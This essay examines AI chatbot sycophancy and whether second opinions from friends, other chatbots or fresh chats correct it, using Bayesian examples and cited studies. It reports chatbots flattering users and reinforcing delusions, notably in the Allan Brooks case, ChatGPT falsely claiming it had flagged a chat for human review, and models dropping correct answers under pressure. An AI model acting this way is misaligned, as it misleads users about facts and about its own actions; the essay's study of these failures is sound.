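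These scores come from about 4,100 sessions in which one AI model probed another and a third judged the result. They are useful for comparing models but are weak evidence of how often real users meet flattery. Anthropic also says the test may miss behavior in very long exchanges, where delusional spirals tend to develop.

Test scores may also differ from what people see in an app. Researchers put the same prompts to four chatbots through the ordinary chat window and through the API, the direct connection that software developers use, and found that social sycophancy differed between the two (*Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026)). A developer could therefore improve a model on a benchmark without improving the product as much.

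### When agreement is right

A chatbot that disagreed more would sometimes disagree with people who were right. Mike Caulfield, who built an AI tool for finding and describing film scenes, gives an example. While *Romancing the Stone* was playing on television, Caulfield described the scene on screen to an AI to find out who was in it. The AI replied that the scene probably didn't exist and that Caulfield had misremembered it.

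Caulfield's *"AI sycophancy" is not always harmful* also gives the hypothetical example of a budgeting spreadsheet that won't accept next year's income because it is higher than last year's, even though the user knows a new contract is coming. No developer can make a model correct users whenever they are wrong, because the model doesn't always know when they are. Caulfield would rather change how people see chatbots, so that they treat a reply as a set of search results instead of somebody's opinion.

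The objection is especially strong for private quarrels. The chatbot has only the man's account of the weekend, so it would be guessing if it told him he had been unfair to his sister. Goldman's arithmetic shows the effect of simply making a chatbot less agreeable. In the earlier example, an adviser said yes to 90% of people who were in the right and 50% of people who were in the wrong. A yes justified 64% confidence that the person was in the right, and a no justified 17%.

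If both rates fell by 30 points, to 60% and 20%, a yes would justify 75% confidence, more than before. But a no would lower confidence only to 33%, a smaller drop than before, and the adviser would wrongly say no to 40% of the people who were in the right, up from 10%. To make both answers more informative, the chatbot has to get better at telling who was right, which would require knowing the sister's side.

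Proponents of changing the chatbot can accept most of this. A chatbot can stop flattering the man without contradicting him, for example by saying that it has heard only one side and asking how his sister would describe the weekend. Caulfield also thinks that corrections are often welcome on personal matters of money and health, and that a chatbot should probably say when a conspiracy theory is false. The disagreement is mainly about cases where the user knows something that the chatbot can't check.

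### Partial changes and determined users

A newer model can challenge a delusion and still flatter the person who holds it. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), research assistants read conversations between simulated users and two OpenAI models. They described GPT-4o as reinforcing delusions and claiming to be conscious. GPT-5 challenged false claims much more consistently, but one research assistant noted that it often began its correction with a short remark that seemed to validate the user's conspiracy beliefs. Another saw it redirect the user and reinforce the delusion in the same sentence. A user looking for support may remember the opening remark and skip the correction that follows.

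Users can also keep asking a chatbot until it agrees with them. In *FIGS*, GPT-6 Astra gave in to a mistaken user in 27.4% of conversations. At that rate, a user who opened three new conversations would have a 62% chance of at least one sycophantic one, if the outcomes were independent. At 3.1%, the rate with the accuracy instruction, the chance would be 9%. Both figures are probably too high, since a model that resists once is likely to resist the same question again. But they suggest that asking repeatedly works much less well when the chatbot is seldom sycophantic.

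Someone who finds one chatbot too blunt can easily switch to a more agreeable one, since the most sycophantic model in *FIGS* failed about two and a half times as often as the least sycophantic. Many people might want to switch, because just over half of the participants in one experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues preferred to continue with the sycophantic AI. A developer that makes its chatbot less sycophantic when others don't may therefore lose some of the users who most need a frank answer.

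Only someone who wants agreement quite badly will reword a question three times or switch to another company's chatbot. The man who quarrelled with his sister asked once, and may have wanted to know whether he was in the right. A less sycophantic default would help him even if he never rang a friend, though it would do less for someone who had already decided what the answer should be.

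## Whether a second opinion is independent of the first

Suppose the man calls a friend, who also says he was in the right. How much more confident this should make him depends on whether the friend's errors are independent of the chatbot's. If whatever misled the chatbot would also have misled the friend, the friend's agreement adds little, even if the friend is honest.

In this example, a man starts at even odds on a yes-or-no question and hears from two advisers who are each right 80% of the time. Both say yes. In the table, the second adviser sometimes repeats the first one's answer instead of judging the question.

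| Second adviser | Both say yes if he was right | Both say yes if he was wrong | Confidence after two yeses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges independently | 64% | 4% | 94% |
| Copies the first half the time | 72% | 12% | 86% |
| Always copies the first | 80% | 20% | 80% |

Each percentage in the middle row except the last is the average of those above and below it. For the last, two yeses are six times as likely if he was right as if he was wrong, which gives odds of 6 to 1, or 86%.

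A no from the second adviser is stronger evidence than a yes. Someone who copies half the time contradicts the first adviser only 16% of the time, compared with 32% for someone who never copies. But a contradiction can't be a copy, so it counts as much as one from someone who never copies and takes the man back to 50%.

Independence alone is also not enough. Two advisers who say yes to everybody are technically independent, but after hearing yes from both, the man should still be only 50% confident that he is in the right. Advisers who lean towards the asker might say yes to 90% of people in the right and 50% of people in the wrong. Two yeses from them would justify 76% confidence if their errors are independent, and 64% if they always go wrong together.

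### Agreement that feels like evidence

People tend to find agreement reassuring without asking where it came from. In *Spurious Consensus and Opinion Revision*, Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky (2009) had people estimate the calories in foods such as a cup of yogurt. Participants then saw three other people's estimates, could revise their own, and bet on their accuracy. Sometimes the three estimates were independent, and sometimes the researchers had picked ones close to the participant's first guess. Participants were more accurate after seeing the independent estimates but more confident after seeing the ones picked to be close to their own.

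Someone who calls only the friends likely to agree with him is selecting opinions in the same way. The calorie experiment suggests he will be more confident and, on average, less accurate than if he had chosen whom to call at random.

*Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) tested whether people can correct for a shared source when they know exactly how it affects the numbers they see. Participants estimated how many items were in an imaginary container. In one task, four computers produced independent estimates of 12, 9, 10 and 0, so the best guess was their average, 7.75. One group saw those four estimates. Another saw the first computer's 12, then the average of 12 and each of the other estimates, which gave 10.5, 11 and 6.

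Both groups had the same information, since doubling 10.5 and subtracting 12 gives the hidden 9. But in the second group the 12 affects all four messages, and simply averaging them gives 9.88. The median answer was 8 in the first group and 9.1 in the second. Beliefs differed in the expected direction in nine of the ten tasks.

Enke and Zimmermann found that the median participant who saw overlapping messages scored 0.68 on a scale where 0 means full correction for the shared source and 1 means none. Most participants scored near 0 or near 1. Tripling the pay made participants work longer but didn't reduce their error.

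The error did nearly disappear when there were only two computers and one overlapping message. It also mostly disappeared when participants worked through both kinds of task, which drew their attention to the overlap. So people seem able to make the correction once they notice that it's needed. But Enke and Zimmermann explained the overlap to their participants in detail, whereas nobody tells the man what his friend's opinion is based on, so he may miss the overlap even with only one chatbot and one friend.

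Knowing that separate sources deserve more belief than a single source may not help people much. In four other experiments, people were as confident in a conclusion that came from one original source as in one that several sources had reached separately, sometimes just after they had stated this principle.

### One side of the story

The friend and the chatbot may both know about the weekend only from the man. Suppose he is equally likely to have been in the right or in the wrong, and that his account always makes him look right if he was, and does so half the time if he wasn't. A listener who judges accounts perfectly will side with him whenever his account makes him look right, which justifies 67% confidence that he was. Ten such listeners who hear the same account will all give the same answer, so he should still be only 67% sure if they side with him. If he counted just five of them as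 separate evidence, he would be 97% sure.

*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) provides some evidence of how much a model's verdict depends on who tells the story. It used 1,591 quarrels from the Reddit forum, each told once from each side. With ordinary instructions, a model cleared both people in a quarrel of blame 24.6% of the time. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* describes such pairs of verdicts as the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, because the two verdicts contradict each other.

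Instructions to be objective cut the share of validating replies from 78% to 50% but reduced the double verdicts only to 19.4%. The model was not much better at looking beyond the account it was given. This may be because part of the problem is in the account itself, and a friend hears the same account.

Researchers have not run the same test on friends. A friend can at least ask what the sister said, but one who doesn't ask resembles the listener in Konigsberg's simulation, who adopts the user's error by believing an honest report.

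### Knowing the first answer

Someone who seeks a second opinion after consulting a chatbot will probably mention what it said, so the second opinion may not be independent. Doctors have long faced this problem, because they often see another doctor's conclusion before giving a second opinion.

Second opinions in medicine often change the diagnosis or treatment. Van Such and colleagues (2017) studied 286 patients whom primary care practices had referred to the Mayo Clinic. The clinic confirmed the original diagnosis for 12%, refined it for 66% and replaced it with a distinctly different one for 21%. Meyer, Singh and Graber (2015) studied nearly 7,000 patients who had asked for a second opinion through a national programme. The second opinion changed the diagnosis for about 15% and the treatment for 37%. These patients had difficult or worrying cases, so the rates would be lower for ordinary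 ones, and a changed diagnosis is not always a better one.

Breast screening provides a cleaner test of whether the second reader should know the first reading. In the Dutch programme, two radiologists read each mammogram. Klompenhouwer and colleagues (2015) found that the programme caught 83% of cancers when the second radiologist could not see the first one's conclusion, and 76% when they could. The programme also called back more healthy women when the radiologists read separately.

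In a randomised trial, Elmore and colleagues (2022) found that skin pathologists who saw an earlier diagnosis shifted towards it, sometimes away from a correct answer. If specialists looking at the same slide can't fully ignore a colleague's conclusion, a friend who has heard the chatbot's answer probably can't fully ignore it either.

AI models can also be swayed by an earlier wrong answer. *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?* (2026) gave models probability problems along with a wrong answer that the user supposedly believed. The wrong answer alone lowered performance by 11%, and adding a deliberately fallacious argument lowered it by 7%. Performance fell by 34% when the argument came from another model that had made that mistake. Pasting one chatbot's reasoning into another and asking whether it is right may therefore be among the worst ways to get a second opinion.

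Discussion between models doesn't reliably fix this. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) describes experiments by Wynn and colleagues in which models debating a question gave up correct answers under pressure from other models, even when the stronger models were in the majority.

The man can avoid some of this at no cost by asking his friend what he thinks before mentioning the chatbot.

### Asking another model

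A second chatbot from another company may make the same mistake as the first, even if the user tells it nothing about the first, because both learned from similar text and similar human ratings.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected from random choice. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when different companies had built them.

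*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports a stronger overlap, with models that missed a question choosing the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, worse than the best single model at 90.5%. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a user who polls them can't tell which one.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much information such a panel contains. The calculation uses the correlation between the models' errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always coincide. For *k* advisers with an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

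k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

The nine models Kohli tested came from seven companies and had an average correlation of 0.39, which made them equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models could never raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% for nine independent models of the same accuracy.

People also share mistakes, but apparently fewer than AI models do. By a rougher estimate, panels of people judging the same items were equivalent to 4.0 to 5.8 independent votes. The gap is larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models from different companies on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical for human forecasters.

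In the example with two advisers, copying half the time is the same as a correlation of 0.5. At Kohli's correlation of 0.39, two yeses would justify 87% confidence, so a second model still helps if it is accurate, though a fifth or sixth opinion adds much less.

Choosing a model from a different family helps less than one might expect. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested 15 models on claims they had to accept or reject. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

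p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, as measured from the models' internal activity. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and it rose slightly when the same activity was read another way.

A more accurate second adviser is usually a better choice than one that differs more from the first. Suppose two models each accept 20% of false claims, and their errors have a correlation of 0.36. Both models then accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this to 8.2%, while halving both error rates and leaving the correlation at 0.36 reduces it to 4.2%.

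These were mostly factual tests, in which no user was hoping for a particular answer. Models also share a tendency toward sycophancy. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) followed 13 versions of models from five lineages through their training. Every untuned model already deferred to claims in the prompt, but these models rarely dropped a stated answer when the user objected. That behavior appeared in every model after the training that turns it into an assistant. So if the man argues with a second chatbot that has sided with his sister, it may well give way too.

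However, some models give way to users more than others. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) put 220 contested questions to six models and found that on public policy they ranged from going along with the user almost every time to pressing their own view or declining to take one. *Recognition Without Authorization* (2026) cites a study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen that found low agreement between models on everyday moral dilemmas. A second model may therefore be more independent when asked about a quarrel than the factual tests suggest. But all the models that Cheng and colleagues tested leaned towards the asker on average, so a second model's disagreement with the user is likely to be more informative than its agreement.

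### What people do with a second opinion

In *Does More Advice Help?*, Lu, Wang and Yin (2024) tested in three experiments whether a second opinion makes people rely on an AI more sensibly. Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative after seeing the verdict of an AI that was right on 15 of them. Over-reliance meant following the AI when it was wrong, and under-reliance meant rejecting it when it was right.

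In the first experiment, with 428 people, some participants also saw another worker's verdict on every review. Over-reliance fell, but under-reliance rose. When the other workers mostly agreed with the AI, over-reliance fell by 12 points and under-reliance rose by 6. Overall accuracy didn't improve, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, so under-reliance was possible on three times as many reviews as over-reliance. If both changes stayed the same size, second opinions would have raised accuracy only for an AI that was right less than about two thirds of the time.

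An adviser who often contradicts a chatbot is clearly not copying it, but may still give bad advice. The agreement rates that Lu and colleagues report imply that the workers who disagreed with the AI most were right only about 42% of the time, worse than a coin toss. Yet their opinions moved participants away from the AI more than those of better judges did. Participants reacted to disagreement about equally whether the AI was right or wrong.

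In the second experiment, researchers told some of the 516 participants that the second opinion came from another AI. The label made no clear difference. Under-reliance rose in all four groups that received second opinions, and accuracy fell in two of them.

In the third experiment, which had 336 participants, people with access to second opinions had to click a button to see one, and only a little over a third ever did. Lu and colleagues compared 31 people who had requested opinions from the workers who mostly agreed with similar people who had no such option. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked and 61% among the others, and under-reliance was not significantly higher among those who asked. Under-reliance did rise among people who requested opinions from the workers who usually disagreed.

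This evidence is encouraging but thin, since it depends on 31 people who chose to ask and might have differed from their matches in other ways. Asking might work because people did it slightly more often when the AI was wrong, but that requires some sense that something is off, which a sycophantic chatbot may remove. The AI in these experiments also couldn't flatter participants, because it didn't know what they thought of the reviews.

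Lu and colleagues used the same workers' verdicts under both the "worker" and "AI" labels, and they called for tests with real second models. Later measurements by Kohli and by Gorbett and colleagues suggest that second opinions would help less in such tests, because a real second model would more often repeat the first one's mistakes and people would see fewer disagreements to react to.

### How Allan Brooks got out

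One well-documented case involved most of these problems, but also a second opinion that worked. Allan Brooks, a father of three from the Toronto area, had used ChatGPT for recipes and financial advice. According to Futurism, he had liquidated his recruiting business during a divorce. In May 2025, after watching a video with his son, he asked ChatGPT about the number pi.

Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT grew over about three weeks to more than a million words and 300 hours. ChatGPT convinced him that he had discovered a new kind of mathematics and that it revealed a danger to internet security. Fortune (2025) reports that he had no history of mental illness. Adler, who used to work on safety at OpenAI, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes ChatGPT encouraging Brooks to build a tractor beam and a personal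 energy shield, urging him to contact the National Security Agency, and treating supposed signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die.

Brooks had doubts throughout. Kashmir Hill and Dylan Freedman, who reported the case in the New York Times in August 2025, counted more than 50 times when he asked ChatGPT for a reality check, and it reassured him each time. These reassurances all came from the source he was trying to check, so they were weaker evidence than their number might suggest. In a sample of 200 of the chatbot's messages, Adler found unwavering agreement in more than 85%.

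He also turned to other people. Some of his friends became excited about the discovery too, but they knew only his version of it. He wrote to experts and officials who might have judged the mathematics for themselves, and almost none of them replied.

Then Brooks described the discovery to Google's Gemini, which he used at work, and asked how likely it was to be real. Gemini replied that the chance was close to zero and that chatbots can produce convincing but false stories. He went back to ChatGPT and confronted it, and it eventually replied that the discovery was not real.

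Even then, ChatGPT gave Brooks false information about what it could do. When he asked it to report the conversation to OpenAI, it replied that it had flagged the exchange for human review. Adler confirmed with the company that ChatGPT had no ability to do this. Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team himself, and the first personal reply explained how to change the name that ChatGPT called him.

A different company's chatbot may not give an independent second opinion if it continues the same conversation. Hill and Freedman gave parts of the original conversation to Gemini and to Anthropic's Claude and had each continue it. Wherever the two models joined, they responded much as ChatGPT had, confirming the breakthroughs. Gemini had been sceptical of Brooks's description in a new conversation, but a Gemini model given the long one went along with it.

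This is one case, and Brooks was already looking for a way to test his belief. Gemini could also have supported that belief. *BrokenMath* (2025) asked eleven models of that year to prove false theorems. All of them sometimes offered a proof, and even the best, GPT-5, did so 28.5% of the time.

### What a fresh chat changes

A chatbot bases each reply on the whole conversation, including its own earlier replies. A new chat contains no earlier praise for it to stay consistent with. Mehta and colleagues found that a chatbot's own past messages did the most to sustain delusions, so removing them should make a difference. *DelusionEval* (2026) supports this. It tested recent models on transcripts from 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, and several of the harmful behaviours became more common as the models were given more of the conversation.

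A new chat may not be completely independent of earlier ones, because many chatbots store facts about their users and add them to later conversations. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found that a stored profile of the user increased agreement by 45% in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% in GPT 4.1 Mini, but had no significant effect on GPT 5.1. In *PersistBench* (2026), switching memory off reduced sycophancy substantially. Someone who wants a second opinion from the same chatbot can therefore make it more independent by switching off memory as well as starting a new chat.

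A new chat also can't help much if the user repeats what was in the old one. A pasted transcript includes the earlier agreement, and a long summary in the user's own words repeats the one-sided account. The model still has the same training, so it is likely to respond to the same story in the same way. Brooks did better when he gave a short description and asked an open question about whether the discovery was likely to be real.

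The man could open a new chat and describe the quarrel as one between two strangers. He could also try a version of the test that Ghosh and colleagues suggest, telling the story from his sister's side in another chat to see whether the chatbot says she was not at fault either. This keeps the chatbot from siding with him to please him, but its answer would still not account for whatever he has forgotten or never knew about her weekend.

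## Whether one dissenting voice is given enough weight

Suppose the man finds a friend who knows his sister and hasn't heard what the chatbot said, and this friend tells him he was in the wrong. Whether that changes his mind depends on how much weight he gives it. People usually give advice too little weight, and even a fair-minded listener who has heard repeated agreement may hardly react to one objection. But objections backed by good evidence have weakened some firmly held beliefs.

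### How far people move towards advice

Psychologists study this with judge-adviser experiments. A participant, the judge, estimates some quantity, sees an adviser's estimate and then gives a final answer. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the adviser's estimate that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who first estimates 40, is advised 60 and settles on 46 has moved 6 of a possible 20 towards the advice, giving it a weight of 0.3. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

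Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, asked 30 students for the dates of 15 historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal, then showed them another student's answer to each question. The students earned a bonus for accuracy. Their advisers were about as accurate as they were, so splitting the difference, which means giving the advice a weight of 0.5, would have been sensible. But the students gave the advice an average weight of only 0.27, and 28 of the 30 averaged less than 0.5. Using the correct dates, Yaniv calculated that the best weight would have averaged 0.44.

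Even at this low weight, the advice reduced the students' average error by a fifth, from 56 years to 45. Most of the benefit came from considering a second opinion at all, since adding the missing 0.17 to every weight would have reduced the remaining error by only 3% to 6%.

The same weight would help the man less, because he starts from a distorted belief. Say he is 80% sure he was in the right and his friend puts the chance at 20%. If he gives his friend's view a weight of 0.3, he moves only to 62%, so he still thinks he was probably in the right.

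Yaniv also found that people tended to give advice less weight the further it was from their own estimate. In a second experiment, the more knowledgeable half of the participants gave a weight of 0.33 to advice close to their own view and 0.17 to advice far from it. The less knowledgeable half did not give distant advice less weight. In a third experiment, where the computer placed the advice a set number of years from the participant's estimate, both groups gave less weight to more distant advice.

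People can move a long way towards distant advice even if they cover only a small share of the gap. In the third experiment, the more knowledgeable participants moved roughly 5 years towards advice that was about 18 years away, and roughly 17 years towards advice that was about 72 years away. *Effects of Distance between Initial Estimates and Advice on Advice Utilization* likewise found that people moved further in absolute terms when the advice was more distant. So the friend probably wouldn't change the man's mind more by pretending to half agree with him.

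A dissenter is less likely to persuade someone who has other opinions to draw on. In *Using advice from multiple sources to revise and improve judgments*, Yaniv and Milyavsky gave people two, four or eight opinions at once. People tended to drop the opinions furthest from their own and average the rest. If two chatbots and a loyal brother agree with a man and one friend disagrees, he is likely to drop the friend's opinion.

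Yaniv argues that people discount advice because they know the reasons for their own opinion but not the adviser's. More knowledgeable people can think of more reasons for their own opinion, so they discount advice more. A sycophantic chatbot could have a similar effect by supplying arguments for what the user already thinks. The user would then resist advice as an expert does, but without an expert's accuracy. This is an inference from Yaniv's account, and none of these experiments tested it.

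It also helps to hear other opinions before forming one's own. In *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions*, Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2011) ran experiments on estimating the calories in foods, and prevented some participants from making an independent estimate before they saw other people's. Those participants favoured their own view less and were more accurate. The man took part in the quarrel, so he can't avoid having a view of it, but he could ring his friend before he asks the chatbot.

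### Five agreements and one objection

Repeated agreement can make one objection almost useless, even to someone who weighs it correctly. Suppose the man starts at even odds that he was in the right, asks the chatbot about the quarrel on five evenings, and hears each time that he was. He thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time and counts each answer as independent, so he multiplies his odds by 4 five times and reaches 1,024 to 1. His friend, who really is right 80% of the time, then says he was in the wrong. He divides his odds by 4, which leaves them at 256 to 1, so he is still 99.6% sure he was in the right.

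| Agreements he counts as evidence | Confidence before the friend's no | Confidence after it |
|---|---|---|
| None, because he recognises them as empty | 50% | 20% |
| One | 80% | 50% |
| Two | 94% | 80% |
| Three | 98% | 94% |
| Five | 99.9% | 99.6% |

This man has given his friend's answer exactly the weight it deserves, although he has moved less than 1% of the way towards his friend's view and would look very stubborn in a judge-adviser experiment. He made his mistake in counting the chatbot's answers, and urging him to listen to his friends more carefully would not correct it.

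He would need five dissenting friends, judging independently, to get back to 50%. One friend could also get him there by convincing him that the chatbot would have said yes whatever he had done. If he also accepts that friend's own verdict, he drops to 20%. If the friend persuades him only that the five answers were one opinion repeated, that opinion and the friend's verdict cancel out, which leaves him at 50%. Enke and Zimmermann's participants mostly made this kind of correction once something drew their attention to the overlap, so it may be easier to get him to reconsider how much the chatbot's answers should count than to find enough friends to outweigh them.

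The example exaggerates what happens to most people. People in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues felt more in the right after a single conversation with an AI that agreed with them, but they were far from certain. The arithmetic is more relevant to someone like Allan Brooks, who asked ChatGPT for reassurance more than 50 times.

Users may also treat a chatbot's answer as a guide to what other people think. Conlon and Schwardmann found that talking to their ChatGPT-like chatbot brought participants' beliefs about other people's choices closer together, by 0.11 standard deviations. They infer that participants thought they had learned something about other people from the conversation. To a user who thinks this way, a dissenting friend may seem to disagree with people in general as well as with the chatbot.

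### What an objection does to trust in the friend

If the man doesn't know how good a judge his friend is, the objection is also evidence about the friend's judgment. Suppose he is still 99.6% sure he was in the right and asks a colleague, who he thinks is equally likely to be right 80% of the time or to be only guessing. The colleague also says he was in the wrong.

The man is nearly certain he was in the right. If he was, a reliable colleague would say no only 20% of the time, while a guesser would say no half the time. By Bayes' rule, the colleague's no should lower his confidence that the colleague is reliable from 50% to about 29%. His confidence in his own position barely changes. The table shows the effect of the same objection at other levels of confidence.

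| Confidence before the colleague's no | Confidence after it | Trust that the colleague is reliable |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 35% | 50% |
| 80% | 68% | 39% |
| 94% | 90% | 32% |
| 99.6% | 99.3% | 29% |

The loss of trust also affects later conversations. If the man has no opinion on a new question, a no from this colleague would once have lowered his belief from 50% to 35%, but now lowers it only to 41%. A colleague who objects early loses little or no credibility, while one who waits until the man is certain loses a good deal and barely changes his mind.

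People seem to reason roughly this way. In psychology experiments with short messages, people trusted a source less after it made an unexpected claim, and gave less weight to claims from sources they trusted less.

The same reasoning also favors a source that agrees. *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification* (2026) presents an economic model in which people check an answer less if it confirms what they already believe than if it surprises them. An adviser in that model becomes sycophantic because agreeing answers get less scrutiny, even though nobody rewards agreement. If the man behaves like the people in the model, he will question his friend closely and accept the chatbot's answer with little checking.

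Differences in trust can also move two people's beliefs further apart when both hear the same evidence. Say the man is 60% sure he was in the right and his wife thinks the chance is 40%. Both know that the chatbot sided with him and that the friend did not. He thinks the chatbot is right 80% of the time and the friend 65%. She thinks the chatbot's answer is worthless as evidence and the friend is right 80% of the time. If both update correctly, he becomes 76% sure he was in the right, and she puts the chance at 14%.

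Philosophers who study such models have shown that a difference in starting opinion can't produce this result by itself. If the couple agreed on how much to trust each source, the same evidence would move them in the same direction. They also couldn't move in opposite directions after hearing only the friend, as long as both thought the friend more reliable than guessing. So if the wife wants her husband to take the friend seriously, she might do better to discuss why the chatbot took his side than to keep arguing about the weekend.

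### Objections that come with evidence

This arithmetic weights an objection only by how much the listener trusts the person who makes it. It leaves out the reasons a friend can give, which the man can partly judge for himself.

The best evidence on whether giving reasons changes beliefs comes from work with people who believe conspiracy theories. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked believers to describe a theory and their evidence for it, then had GPT-4 Turbo argue against it in conversation. Belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months. *Science*, which published the paper, later issued an expression of concern about errors in the data and screening. The corrected data that Costello and colleagues released in September 2026, with 2,044 participants in the main analyses, still show a reduction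 of about 20%. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* reports that the political scientist Brendan Nyhan and students reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) ran two further experiments with 2,193 American adults to find out why the dialogues work. In the first, they changed one feature of the conversation at a time.

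| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| Standard dialogue | 10.9 |
| Participants knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Removing the evidence was the only change that clearly weakened the effect. The experiment could reliably detect only gaps of at least 6 or 7 points, so it could have missed smaller differences between the other versions. In the second experiment, one message tailored to the participant's reasons had an estimated 79% of the effect of a full dialogue, so a friend with a good case may need to make it only once.

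Good arguments had more effect on people who trusted AI, but they also worked on people with little trust in it. When the researchers pooled the second experiment with the two from 2024, people with low trust still lowered their belief by 10.7 points more than a control group. The researchers also asked whether people close to the participant had agreed with the theory. This is the closest the research comes to testing one dissenting voice against repeated agreement. They found no clear sign that such agreement blocked the effect, though it may have weakened it. Compared with the control group, the dialogue lowered belief by 7.3 points among the quarter of participants with the most agreement around them, and by 13.1 points among all participants.

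Giving reasons also works better than flatly contradicting someone. Hopkins, Costello and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues on Democracy*, studied 1,802 Republicans who endorsed claims of fraud in the 2020 election. A dialogue that answered the participant's own claims reduced belief more than just stating that the claim was wrong, and those who believed most strongly changed most. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) found that dialogues also reduced belief in conspiracy theories about the shootings of Donald Trump and Charlie Kirk soon after they happened, when there was less evidence to cite.

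These effects are large for this kind of research. *Data from 28,000 people reveals which conspiracy debunking strategies tend to work* (Dolan, 2026) describes a meta-analysis in which successful methods typically reduced belief only modestly. But most people who believed a theory still believed it afterwards. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, the standard dialogue lowered average belief from 80.5 to 65.9, and 23% of those who had leaned towards the theory ended up leaning against it. Measured in odds, that average drop is about as large as the one that should follow when an adviser who is right 68% of the time says the theory is false.

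*Just the Facts* suggests that people might be as persuasive as the AI if they could offer comparable evidence. Few people could do that for every conspiracy theory a believer might name. But in a private quarrel, a friend who was there has evidence that no chatbot has. A friend's unsupported opinion is closer to the simple statement in the election study.

A poor objection may also do some harm. Participants who thought the counterarguments they had heard before were weak changed their minds less. They may have been harder to convince in the first place, or bad arguments from friends may have made them more likely to dismiss good ones.

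### Sincere objections and devil's advocates

If nobody around the man disagrees with him, he could ask a friend to argue his sister's side, or tell a chatbot to do it. Work by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth suggests that this is a weak substitute for someone who really disagrees.

Spirituality & Health's *How to Make the Best Decisions* (2018) describes one of Nemeth's experiments. Participants discussed how much compensation to award in a legal case, and each learned that two others shared their preference for a low award. In some groups another person, B, favoured a high award. Participants believed either that this was B's real opinion or that the experimenter had asked B to play devil's advocate. The researchers had written B's arguments in advance, so they were the same in both cases.

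Participants then listed their thoughts about the case. A devil's advocate mostly led people to think of further support for their original view, while a sincere dissenter led them to consider the question more widely. A follow-up, *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001), counted the solutions people proposed and rated their quality. Sincere dissent again did better, whether or not participants knew what the devil's advocate really thought. Nemeth's explanation, in Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil’s Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, is that people can't properly argue with someone who is only pretending.

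A friend who says "just to play devil's advocate" before criticising the man may therefore give him practice in defending himself. If the friend thinks the man was unfair, the friend would do better to say so outright.

These experiments seem to conflict with the conspiracy dialogues, where the AI was in effect an assigned opponent and belief fell even when participants knew its purpose. But Nemeth measured how people thought, not whether they changed their minds, and B had no body of facts that participants lacked. An objection that contains new evidence may not need a sincere objector. In a quarrel, where much depends on judgment, the man may learn more from knowing that someone he respects really thinks he was wrong. Asch's students seemed to benefit in that way from a partner who offered no arguments.

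### Correcting people whom a chatbot has misled

Nobody appears to have published the most direct test, which would be to expose people to a sycophantic chatbot, give a random half of them a dissenting opinion from another person, and then measure what they all believe.

*People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) compared advice from an AI, advice from a person and no advice, but did not give anyone both kinds, so it doesn't directly test how people weigh one against the other. Neither kind of advice changed what people did when their choices had real consequences. Their confidence in their decisions didn't clearly differ either, averaging 82.7 with AI advice, 83.4 with human advice and 78.7 with none.

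The closest evidence comes from a set of experiments by Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. In the first, 1,092 Americans named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it, which averaged 55 out of 100. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards then argued for or against the theory. Arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points.

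The researchers then told that group that the AI had misled them, and had them talk to a second AI that rebutted each false claim. Belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. In a second experiment, which used the ordinary GPT-4o, belief rose by 11.9 points and then fell by 15.4. One participant in that experiment was 49% sure that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. The first conversation raised this to 99%, and the correction lowered it to 10%.

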